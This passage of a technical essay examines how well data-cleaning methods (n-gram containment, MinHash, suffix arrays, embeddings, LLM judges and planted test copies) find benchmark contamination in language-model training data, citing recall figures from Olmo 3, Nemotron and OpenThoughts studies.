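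PaLM's rule also uses a containment score, the share of an item's 8-grams found in the corpus, so it finds a quoted question however long the page is. Some deduplication tools also measure containment. According to Khan and colleagues, the developers of the Dolma and DataComp-LM datasets used a Bloom filter, a compact index built from hashes, to compare each text's n-grams with those already seen. *DataComp-LM* (2024) warns that MinHash and its Bloom-filter tool define duplicates differently, so their removal rates don't show which has the higher recall.

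Another solution is chunking, which cuts documents into pieces about as long as a benchmark item and compares each piece with the item. If a page is cut into 60-word chunks that don't overlap, a cut may fall in the middle of a 60-word question. The chunks on either side then each share 26 shingles with the question, for a similarity of only 0.30. If a new chunk starts every 30 words, so that chunks overlap by half, the best-matching chunk has a similarity of at least 0.58. To guarantee 0.8, a new chunk must start at least every 13 words, which makes about 150 chunks from a 2,000-word page. Chunks must also be close to the item's length, because a 20-word item quoted in a 60-word chunk has a similarity of only 0.29.

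A suffix array finds repeated strings without splitting the text into chunks. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Two copies of a passage end up next to each other, so a program can find them by checking how many tokens neighbouring entries share. The length of the surrounding pages doesn't affect the match, but a single changed word ends it.

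The minimum match length determines which items a suffix-array search can find. Lee and colleagues examined 25-token matches and found no false positives, but doubled the minimum to 50 tokens for safety. In one of their datasets, which consists of single sentences, 90% of the texts are shorter than that, so the search couldn't match them even if they were identical. The search would also miss the tank problem unless the text around both copies matched. On C4, a large set of web pages, 23% of the training examples that their MinHash search removed had no verbatim match of 50 tokens anywhere in the data.

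Developers often combine these methods. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a multilingual dataset, first used SimHash, a hashing method that gives similar texts similar codes. SimHash marked about 0.7% of web documents as near-duplicates, but it also wrongly matched long documents, so the paper switched to suffix arrays for documents over 6,000 characters and found that 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the repetition lies in passages shared by otherwise different documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also searches for repeated segments after a MinHash pass over whole documents.

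Searching a corpus in separate shards can cause more misses than any of these settings. *Olmo 3* removed identical documents across the whole corpus, divided the remaining 12.7 billion into 32 shards, and ran MinHash separately on each. If documents go to shards at random, two near-duplicates land in the same shard only 1 time in 32, so the MinHash stage never compares about 97% of near-duplicate pairs. These misses are less harmful for deduplication, where removing most copies of a heavily repeated page is already useful. An auditor who searched for benchmark items this way would have to put the benchmark in every shard.

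### Embedding search

Embedding search compares meaning instead of strings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program measures how close two embeddings are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The method can match reworded benchmark items, but how often it does depends heavily on the kind of rewording.

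Chunk size matters here as well. The embedding of a long page reflects all its topics, so one quoted question may barely affect it. Many embedding models also use only the start of a long text. The model that Silcock and colleagues used takes only the first 512 tokens, so a question further down the page would not affect the embedding at all. *Nemotron-CC-Math* embedded whole documents and removed any with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a benchmark question or answer. This removed less than 0.002% of the documents. The figure may be low because most of the sources had already been decontaminated, but a search that compares entire web pages with single questions would also find little in contaminated data.

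The similarity threshold is hard to choose because unrelated questions on the same subject already resemble each other. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) plotted the similarities between different questions within subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It found that a threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra but makes reworded sociology questions difficult to identify, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. With the threshold set at 0.5 for both subjects, a multilingual embedding model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985 on reworded sociology questions and 0.111 on reworded US history questions.

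In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) still used a fixed threshold, applying 0.85 to benchmarks in medicine, history and general reasoning, and reported contamination scores of at most 0.009. Yang and colleagues found differences between subjects, so the same low score may reflect clean data in one subject and a high miss rate in another. An auditor could instead set each subject's threshold just above the similarity of questions known to be unrelated. That would make false-positive rates more even across subjects, but the miss rate would still depend on how far the similarity of real copies exceeds that of unrelated questions.

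A loose threshold produces many matches to review. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, compared benchmarks with Tülu 3, an open set of training examples for chat models. Embedding search flagged 83% of the items in GSM8K, and an LLM judge confirmed 4.4%. For HumanEval, the shares were 100% and 46.3%. The judge checked only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed shares may be too low. In their example of an embedding match, the question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" retrieved a request for an article about checking user input. The article explains how such checks prevent SQL injection, so whether the match counts as contamination depends on the definition.

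They also discarded embedding matches with a similarity above 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching had already caught them. But a copy with a few changed words could score 0.97 without matching exactly, and the n-gram check could miss it too if the changes broke up enough of its 8-grams. Their own results give reason to worry about the n-gram check. Open-Platypus, a training set known to include problems from the MATH benchmark, contained exact matches for 97.8% of the MATH items, but the n-gram check flagged only 42.8%, so it missed more than half of the verbatim copies, possibly because it compared items only with chunks that an earlier step had retrieved.

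Top-k retrieval needs no similarity threshold. For each benchmark item, it passes the k closest training texts to a judge, no matter how similar they are. Yang and colleagues built their tool this way, with GPT-4 as the judge, and used k = 1 for some datasets. The method adapts to each subject, but it misses a real copy if k unrelated texts lie closer to the item, which becomes more likely as the corpus grows. It also finds at most k copies of each item, so with k = 1 it would miss at least nine of ten copies.

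### Recall against human labels

Most descriptions of deduplicated datasets report the settings and the amount of text removed, neither of which shows how many duplicates remain. Measuring recall requires finding all the duplicates in a collection by other means. Silcock and colleagues could do this with American newspapers, which used to reprint articles from news agencies, almost always within a few days. Annotators therefore needed to compare only articles from about the same date.

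The annotators reviewed every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. They counted two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original, however much editors had cut them or scanning had garbled them. They did not count an updated version of a story as a duplicate. Including extra articles for training, the dataset has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. The annotators started from groups proposed by a very loose 5-gram search, which could favour n-gram methods, but they also reviewed every article the search had left ungrouped.

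These real copies were far less similar than the usual thresholds require. The average Jaccard similarity of a duplicate pair was 0.30 with three-word shingles and 0.23 with five-word shingles. In 19% of pairs, the two articles had no 10-gram in common, so even a search that requires only one shared 10-gram would miss at least those pairs.

Silcock and colleagues then measured how well each method's groups of duplicates matched the annotators' groups. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. The index penalizes both misses and false matches, so it does not measure recall alone.

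| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Hashing | 73.7 |
| Full n-gram comparison | 75.0 |
| Embeddings trained on labelled duplicates | 91.5 |
| The same embeddings, with a second model checking the closest matches | 93.7 |
| Embeddings without this training | 70.0 |

Comparing all n-grams did little better than hashing, so most of the loss came from relying on shared n-grams rather than from hashing. The untrained embeddings did worse than hashing, which suggests that the trained embeddings' advantage came from training on labelled duplicates. Hashing also did worse on poorer text, scoring 85.7 on the articles from 1974 but 57.8 on those from 1930, which had more scanning errors. The researchers examined 50 duplicates that the trained embeddings missed. Of these, 24 involved articles with part of the text missing and 16 involved very poor scans.

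When they hashed the ten million articles with a very lenient setting, 15 bands of 2, they found 486,460 distinct reprinted articles with an average of 11.55 copies each. The embeddings found 810,080, with an average of 6.41 copies, close to the 6.3 in the labelled data. At this setting, the hashing had probably merged unrelated articles into large groups while still missing many real reprints.

They also searched for benchmark items in 13 million web news articles, using stricter hashing with 10-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, a rule that earlier researchers had used to keep test data out of training. In ReCoRD, a reading test built from news stories, the embeddings found 519 duplicates and hashing found 2. A manual check of a sample put the embeddings' false-positive rate at 3%, so hashing found less than 1% of the duplicates known to exist. Its true recall is unknown because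 nobody labelled the whole set. Among the web news articles, hashing also found 7,195 groups of apparent duplicates that the embeddings had missed, and about 56% of those checked were real.

### What carries over to short items

The candidate formula applies to texts of any length, but the similarity of a copy falls much faster for short texts. Suppose an item has m shingles of w words each, and a copy changes one word near the middle. The change replaces w shingles, so m − w remain in common and the two texts together have m + w. The Jaccard similarity is

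(m − w)/(m + w).

With five-word shingles, changing one word reduces the similarity to 0.995 for a 2,000-word document, 0.84 for a 60-word item and 0.52 for a 20-word item. Any item shorter than 49 words falls below the usual threshold of 0.8 after one such change. A 13-gram search would still find a 40-word item after one change, because at least 19 words in a row stay the same. For short items, near-duplicate detection at that threshold can therefore be less tolerant of edits than the n-gram search it is meant to improve on.

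Shorter shingles and lower thresholds help, but short items also share more of their text by chance. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different algebra questions that each ask about a pair of statements and offer the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". The questions contain so few other words that the shared options account for a large part of their similarity.

The figures from newspapers can't serve as miss rates for benchmarks, because benchmark copies differ from their originals in other ways than newspaper copies do. Scanning errors are rare in copies of recent test questions, but websites often change the formatting or leave out the answer options. If a 40-word item has 20 words of options and a page reproduces only the question, the similarity is 0.44 even when the auditor compares the item with exactly the right chunk. The containment score is also 0.44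 for the whole item, but 1 if the auditor searches for the question separately.

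## Paraphrases, translations and equivalent problems

*K2-Horizon* reports contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data, but warns that its 8-gram search won't find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. To measure how many such items a search misses, researchers need rewritten items that they didn't get from the search itself. Some have rewritten test questions themselves, and others have searched real training data with methods that depend less on wording.

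### Rewritten test questions

In 2023, Yang and colleagues rewrote benchmark questions and tested how well several methods detected the rewritten versions. Each test included 100 pairs that matched a question with its rewritten version and 100 random pairs. The table shows the range of F1 scores across three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, sociology and US history).

| Method | Verbatim copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
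|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram search | 0.82–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA model) | 0.98–0.995 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings (multilingual model) | 0.94–1 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| LLM judge | 1 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The results for HumanEval were similar. The 10-gram search scored 0 on solutions rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript. Embeddings scored at least 0.90 on the Python versions but 0.44 to 0.79 on the C and JavaScript versions, while the judge scored at least 0.97 on all three.

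The 10-gram search found none of the 100 rewritten questions, so its F1 score was 0. However, Yang and colleagues had discarded rewrites that string matching still recognized, so this score can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary paraphrases a 10-gram search would miss. The judge's result is more informative. Its lowest F1 score was 0.94, on reworded sociology questions, with no false positives, so it missed about 11 of the 100. A real search would probably do worse, because it first has to retrieve the right text from a corpus, and the retrieved texts are harder to tell apart than random pairs.

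Yang and colleagues also ran the judge on real training data and found rewritten versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's 164 problems in a 4 GB subset of The Stack, a large collection of public code. The share was 15.9% in 2.4 GB of StarCoder-Data, another code collection, and 8.5% in 16 GB of code from RedPajama, a general training corpus. The full corpora presumably contain rewritten versions of more problems.

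Some of these texts probably arose without anyone copying a test. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems. The training split of the MATH benchmark includes a problem about how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and the test split includes the same problem reworded as how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11.

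### Contamination across languages

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets. They found that 56% of the datasets' language versions were translations from English. An English test question in a training corpus can therefore contaminate a benchmark in Swahili or Korean.

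Such a leak matters only if models carry what they learn from one language to another. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on translated test questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained each copy on one benchmark in one of seven languages, then tested it in English. English scores rose in 35 of the 42 cases. On the mathematics benchmark MathQA, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the training language.

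All seven declines were on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, possibly because of poor translations. Translations into European languages generally raised English scores more than translations into Asian languages did. Training covered the translated questions 36 times, so the size of the gains doesn't indicate how much a few translated copies in a large corpus would raise scores.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) finetuned four small models on English questions mixed with Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test questions. In all four models, English accuracy rose with each increase. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% with no translations to 69.0% with all of them, while Qwen3 1.7B rose only from 55.3% to 58.1%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the comparison run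 didn't include unrelated Arabic questions in place of the translated ones.

Abbas and colleagues also applied a test for unusually high model confidence in the English wording, and it did no better than chance on MMLU. An auditor who combines an English overlap search with an English memorization test could therefore miss the same translated items with both.

Machine translation can copy one leaked test item into many languages. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 155 million English web documents to create training data in 36 languages. They trained models with and without n-gram decontamination of the English source and concluded that contamination in the source didn't explain their models' gains. They considered the risk low and released the translations without decontaminating them.

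A benchmark question that remains in the English source could appear in all 36 languages. Auditors of this corpus can search the English text and trace any match to its translations, because each translation keeps the identifier of its source document.

### Equivalent solutions in code

Two programs can do the same thing with different variable names, spacing and comments. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions of MBPP and HumanEval in the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of The Stack. They scored each match from 0 to 100 in two ways and kept the higher score:

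- The surface score uses edit distance to compare the solution with every passage of the same length, so it tolerates small changes anywhere.
- The structural score comes from Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. It compares syntax trees, which represent how a program is built but leave out names and layout.

The two scores detect different kinds of copies. One file in The Stack contained an MBPP solution almost character for character, but a programmer had turned most of it into comments. Its surface score was 91, but its structural score was 0 because comments aren't part of the syntax tree. Another program had the same structure as an MBPP solution but used different names. Its surface score was 79 and its structural score was 93.

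Counting only perfect scores, Riddell and colleagues found solutions to 20.8% of MBPP problems and 18.9% of HumanEval problems in The Stack, and to 3.6% and 12.2% in the Pile. They note that The Stack had already gone through string-based decontamination for both benchmarks, so the earlier search missed these matches. The totals depend heavily on the threshold. If any score above 80 counts, the share of HumanEval found in The Stack rises to 63.4%.

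Even the count of perfect matches misses some real matches and includes some false ones. Riddell and colleagues looked for only one correct solution to each problem, although most problems have several. To save computing time, they ran Dolos only on the 500 passages with the best surface scores for each problem, so it missed any structurally identical program whose text was too different to rank among them. Dolos also gave a perfect score to a function that counts values of zero or less, when the MBPP solution was meant to count positive numbers.

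### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for a wider range of equivalents. Their definition covers any training text that suffices to solve the benchmark item, including a harder problem that contains it. Their search of Olmo 3's data had four steps:

1. They split all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, about 260 GB of text in total, and computed an embedding for each chunk.
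2. For each benchmark item, they took the 0.1% of chunks with the highest cosine similarity in each of five datasets. From these they selected either the 100 closest or a random 100.
3. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each selected chunk was a duplicate and how it related to the item.
4. Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had accepted, to reduce false positives.

A search of 1% of the pretraining data found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the 468 Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem. These shares are minimums for the whole corpus, because the other 99% went unsearched and checking more candidates per item turned up more duplicates.

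The method found no duplicates of the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. It found few reworded versions of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced developers' published decontamination methods, added some standard baselines, and measured what share of the confirmed pairs each one removed.

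| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

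All the methods combined still miss 89% of Codeforces pairs and over 99% of MBPP pairs. Code embeddings did no better than string matching on MBPP, so embeddings alone don't solve the problem.

### What the miss rate is relative to

These percentages describe only the pairs that one embedding search found and one judging process accepted. They equal the miss rate for all duplicates only if the published methods would remove the same share of the duplicates that the search didn't find.

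That share could be lower or higher, because duplicates with low embedding similarity never reached the judges. Most of them probably share little wording with the benchmark items, so string matching would miss them too, and the true miss rate would be higher than estimated. But string matching can find a question quoted inside a long chunk whose embedding mostly reflects other text. Leaving out such pairs raises the estimated miss rate.

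Earlier cleaning may also have inflated the measured miss rate, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated the data and may have removed many of the copies that string matching finds most easily. Suppose a corpus originally contains 1,000 duplicates and a search removes 400 of them. Running the same search on the remaining 600 would find none, so the search would appear to miss 100% of duplicates, although it originally missed 60%.

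The effect in Olmo 3 can't have been this extreme for Codeforces, because rerunning the team's pipeline still removed 5.83% of the pairs. But the figures are better read as miss rates for duplicates left after standard cleaning than for all duplicates in the raw data. Any unrelated pairs the judges mistakenly accepted also count as misses.

### Which equivalents should count

Most of the pairs aren't reworded test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort all 1,150 confirmed Codeforces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by type.

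| Type of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

This breakdown gives a minimum miss rate for narrower definitions of contamination. All the methods combined removed 10.87% of the Codeforces pairs. If contamination means only near-verbatim copies, which make up 15.3% of the pairs, the methods missed at least 29% of it (1 − 10.87 / 15.3), even if every pair they removed was a near-verbatim copy. Adding paraphrases and translations, including translations between programming languages, raises the total to 27.1% of pairs and the minimum miss rate to 60%.

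One possible reason string matching missed so many near-verbatim copies is that, for Codeforces, Flash was instructed to count a training text as an exact match even if it reproduced only part of the problem. Such an excerpt can fall below a search's threshold. The narrower definition makes little difference on MBPP, because the methods missed at least about 98% of the near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations.

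The dispute is mainly about the last two rows. A critic can reply that elementary programming tasks recur in any large code corpus and that learning them is legitimate. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate in Olmo 3's data asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The same textbook algorithm solves both, and exercises like the second would exist even if nobody had created MBPP. The judging instructions strengthen this objection because they allowed Gemini 3 Pro to accept a text that supplied an important insight for a major part of the problem, even if the text wasn't enough to solve it.

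Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and, for comparison, on the non-duplicate texts with the closest embeddings. On MuSR, training on duplicates raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%, even on the half of the benchmark whose duplicates the model hadn't seen. Training on similar texts left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, though the model was close to chance on those from the start. They conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains.

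This is good evidence about MuSR, but the critic's objection is about elementary programming, where the results are less clear. On the unseen half of MBPP, accuracy was 53.6% after training on duplicates and 48.8% after training on similar texts, a difference of about one standard error. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, as one would expect if the model had become better at programming in general. The MBPP results therefore fit the critic's view at least as well as they fit the idea that duplicates only inflate the score.

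Spiesberger and colleagues accept a related point, that developers may deliberately train models on every common kind of task. But they argue that developers should then disclose this, since a benchmark score would no longer show how a model handles unfamiliar problems. Their argument holds even if learning the tasks is legitimate. Whether the model has practised sorting may not matter to someone who wants a program that can sort lists, but it matters to someone who uses the score to predict performance on new kinds of problem.

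Developers define contamination differently. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes compact models for robots and other devices, counts a training example as contamination only if its meaning and what it tests both match the benchmark item. It does not count related examples that were constructed independently. NVIDIA's broader rules in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* count a problem with changed numbers as contamination but treat a shared style as harmless. Yang and colleagues left open whether changing only the numbers still leaves a problem contaminated.

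It is also hard to tell from the text alone whether a problem was written independently of the benchmark. CodeAlpaca contains an exercise on adding up the numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval problem. The model that generated the exercise may have been trained on HumanEval, or it may have independently produced one of the most common exercises in programming.

The definition of contamination can change the miss rate more than any improvement to the search. In the invented benchmark, the search flagged 60 items and missed 47, for a miss rate of 44%. Suppose a broader definition also counts 300 unflagged items for which the corpus contains only a different problem solved by the same algorithm. The search has then missed 347 of 407 contaminated items, so the miss rate rises to 85% and the elusion rate rises from 5% to 37%. For MBPP, the broad definition raises the elusion rate to 100%,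 because every item has a duplicate somewhere in Olmo 3's data. No clean items remain for comparison.

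## Planting known copies to measure recall

Every estimate of the missed duplicates in Olmo 3's training data relies on some other search to find them. An auditor can avoid this by planting copies. The auditor alters benchmark items in known ways, mixes these copies with texts that duplicate nothing in the benchmark, and runs the check. Because the auditor knows how many copies were planted, they can calculate the share the check finds, which is its recall for copies of that kind.

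The test needs the unrelated texts because a check that flags everything has perfect recall. They should be hard negatives, meaning texts that resemble the benchmark in subject and style, such as questions from another benchmark in the same field.

Planting the copies in the raw data, rather than adding them at the matching step, lets the auditor also measure losses from files the program skipped, documents it cut short or shards it never compared. The auditor then has to remove the copies before training.

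### How many copies to plant

Suppose an auditor plants n copies of one kind and the check misses x of them. The estimated miss rate is m = x/n. If each copy is an independent trial, an approximate 95% binomial interval is

m ± 1.96 √(m(1 − m)/n).

With 60 misses out of 300, the miss rate is 20%, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

The formula fails if the check misses nothing, because the interval then has zero width. The auditor can instead find the highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time. A check with miss rate m finds all n copies with probability (1 − m)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a check finds all 300 planted copies, its miss rate for that kind of copy is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about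 3,000 copies.

The bound applies only to the kind of copy planted. A check that finds 300 copies with altered punctuation may still miss every translation.

### Thirteen alterations at four strengths

NVIDIA ran a large test of this sort, which it describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Its cleaning pipeline combines three signals:

- Verbatim overlap is the share of a benchmark question's 8-grams and 13-grams that occur in the training sample.
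- Semantic overlap is the highest cosine similarity between any 512-byte chunk of the sample and any 512-byte chunk of the question.
- An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labels the relation between the two texts and rates its severity from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 or more counts as a detection if the label is one that NVIDIA treats as contamination.

NVIDIA made altered copies of every question in two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of long command-line tasks for AI agents, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It altered the questions in 13 ways, from adding stray characters to translating them, at four strengths. This produced 4,361 planted copies for Terminal-Bench and 9,702 for GPQA. A model other than the judge wrote the paraphrases, translations and abstractions, so the judge could not recognize its own rewrites. The hard negatives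 were 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

NVIDIA then measured each signal alone. On Terminal-Bench, verbatim overlap found 26.3% of the planted copies, semantic overlap 61.2% and the judge 87.5%. On GPQA, semantic overlap found 47.4% and the judge 79.1%. NVIDIA attributes the lower figures to GPQA's short questions, which contain less distinctive text. The judge wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 negatives. The other signals flagged none, because NVIDIA had set their thresholds high enough to avoid false positives. The threshold for verbatim overlap was 0.5, so it missed copies that kept only a third of a question's n-grams. A search that accepts a single shared 8-gram would have found more copies and probably flagged more negatives.

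The results by type of alteration count a copy as found if any of the three signals matched it to its own source question.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Upper and lower case switched | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Buried among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
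| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra spaces | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Stray characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Only the end kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Abstraction (a more general problem) | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words dropped | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The misses are concentrated at the highest alteration strengths, where a reader often can no longer tell which question the altered text came from. NVIDIA still counts these texts as contaminated and therefore calls its recall figures conservative. That is fair for the heaviest crops, since a fragment that fits dozens of questions would hardly help a model answer one of them. An auditor could resolve this by having someone read the planted copies and discard those that no longer meet the chosen definition of contamination.

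The number of planted copies makes the results look more precise than they are. GPQA's 9,702 copies are exactly 49 per question, which fits twelve alterations at four strengths plus one verbatim copy. On the same pattern, the 4,361 Terminal-Bench copies come from only 89 tasks. Copies of the same task tend to be found or missed together, because a task with distinctive wording is easy to recognize in most forms. The 95% interval around the 87.5% recall would be about one point either way if all 4,361 copies were independent, but about seven points if the copies of each task were always found or missed together, since the test would then amount to 89 trials. The perfect score for verbatim copies rests on 89 trials for Terminal-Bench and 198 for GPQA, so the true miss rates could be as high as 3.3% and 1.5%.

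Resampling whole questions accounts for this clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of peer review, had similarly clustered data, and its method applies directly here.

 

That 2026 study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. To get a confidence interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each paper together, recalculated the result and repeated this 10,000 times. An auditor can resample benchmark questions in the same way, keeping each question's planted copies together.

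### Copies that never reach the judge

The judge's 87.5% probably isn't the recall of NVIDIA's whole pipeline. On real data, the pipeline shortlists at most 24 training samples for each benchmark question: the top 20 by combined score, plus the top two on each signal. A pair must also reach a semantic overlap of 0.75 or a verbatim overlap of 0.5 before it goes to the judge. The test had 49 planted copies of each question, so the shortlist limit would have capped recall at about 49%. NVIDIA therefore seems to have tested the judge without that limit.

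*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that the pipeline always keeps a contaminated sample if the selection signals miss it. It doesn't report how many planted copies would have passed the selection, but we can still put bounds on the pipeline's recall. Suppose the selection passes a share g of all copies, and the judge would recognize a share j of all copies if it saw them. Recall is then at least g + j − 1 and at most the smaller of g and j. If g were 80% and j were 87.5%, recall would be between 67.5% and 80%. It would be near the top of that range if the copies the judge would miss were mostly ones the selection had also missed, which is plausible for heavily altered text.

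The figures for each alteration also use a looser rule than the live pipeline. They count a match by any signal, whereas the pipeline removes a sample only if the judge agrees. This could matter for a question buried in the middle of a long sample. The judge receives at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end, so if the sample is much longer than that, the question would be left out. Verbatim overlap would still find the question, but the sample would stay in the training data.

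In real data, more texts also compete for places on the shortlist. The test for GPQA mixed the planted copies with about 12,000 other texts, while NVIDIA's post-training data contained roughly 23 million samples, judging by the share NVIDIA removed. A paraphrase that ranks among the top 20 in the test could rank far lower in the real data. Planting a few copies of each question in the full dataset would directly measure how often the shortlist misses them.

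### A test with milder alterations

*OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a training dataset for reasoning models, reports a very different result for a check that uses no embeddings or judge. The check flags a training question if it shares a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark question, or if the two have a character similarity of at least 75%. The similarity is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in the same order in both texts, divided by the length of the longer text.

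The developers planted 3,092 copies of questions from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Some copies were exact, and others had an added phrase such as "Please help me solve this problem", a few synonyms or renamed variables, or changes to punctuation, paragraph breaks and sentence order. The check missed 12 copies, which is a recall of 99.6%, though the paper calls it a "true negative rate". If the copies are treated as independent, the miss rate was between about 0.2% and 0.7%. The check also flagged 1.4% of 3,000 original questions that the developers wrote as negatives.

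String matching found 99.6% of the planted copies in the *OpenThoughts* test and 26.3% in NVIDIA's. The choice of alterations explains much of the gap, since *OpenThoughts* planted no translations, abstractions or heavy crops. *OpenThoughts* also used a looser rule, counting one shared run of 13 tokens as a match, while NVIDIA required half of a question's n-grams to match.

*OpenThoughts* also chose its thresholds using the same planted copies on which it reported recall, which tends to overstate it. Setting the thresholds on copies of some questions and measuring recall on copies of others would have avoided this. Splitting the copies at random wouldn't be enough, because versions of the same question could end up in both sets.

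### Recall depends on what the auditor plants

Overall recall is a weighted average, the sum of w × r over all classes of copy, where w is the class's share of the copies and r is the share of that class the check finds. NVIDIA's signals together found 100% of verbatim copies and 73.6% of abstractions on Terminal-Bench. A test with 80% verbatim copies and 20% abstractions would therefore give a recall of 94.7%. Reversing the proportions would give 78.9% with the same check.

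NVIDIA's own averages also depend on the mix of copy types. Its design produced four times as many copies with dropped words as verbatim copies, because words can be dropped at different strengths and a verbatim copy has only one. Real training data is unlikely to have that ratio.

The auditor could instead weight the classes by their shares in real data, but those shares vary by benchmark. Among the near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations between natural languages that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, near-verbatim copies made up 57% for Codeforces and 10% for MBPP. A string search that found all the near-verbatim copies and nothing else would therefore have a recall of 57% on Codeforces and 10% on MBPP. If NVIDIA's combined signals performed on these duplicates as they did on Terminal-Bench, their recall would be 99% on Codeforces and 97% on MBPP. The shares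 matter less for a check that finds every class about equally well.

If the shares are unknown, an auditor can bound the miss rate using the class with the lowest recall. On Terminal-Bench, text with dropped words had the lowest recall, 67.1%, so the miss rate for any mixture of the 13 alterations would be at most 32.9%. This holds only if the real copies within each class are no harder to find than the planted ones. NVIDIA's figures average four strengths of alteration, so the miss rate could be higher if all the copies in a corpus resembled the strongest version.

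The bound also fails if the list of classes is incomplete. If 30% of the real contamination belongs to classes that nobody planted, and the check finds none of it, recall could be as low as 0.7 × 67.1%, or 47%. NVIDIA's list has gaps. None of its alterations changes only the numbers in a problem, although the judge's instructions count such a problem as contamination. The test also applied one alteration at a time, but NVIDIA found real training samples that combined two. They were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes the test as a proxy that doesn't cover every way contamination arises.

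### Comparing planted copies with real ones

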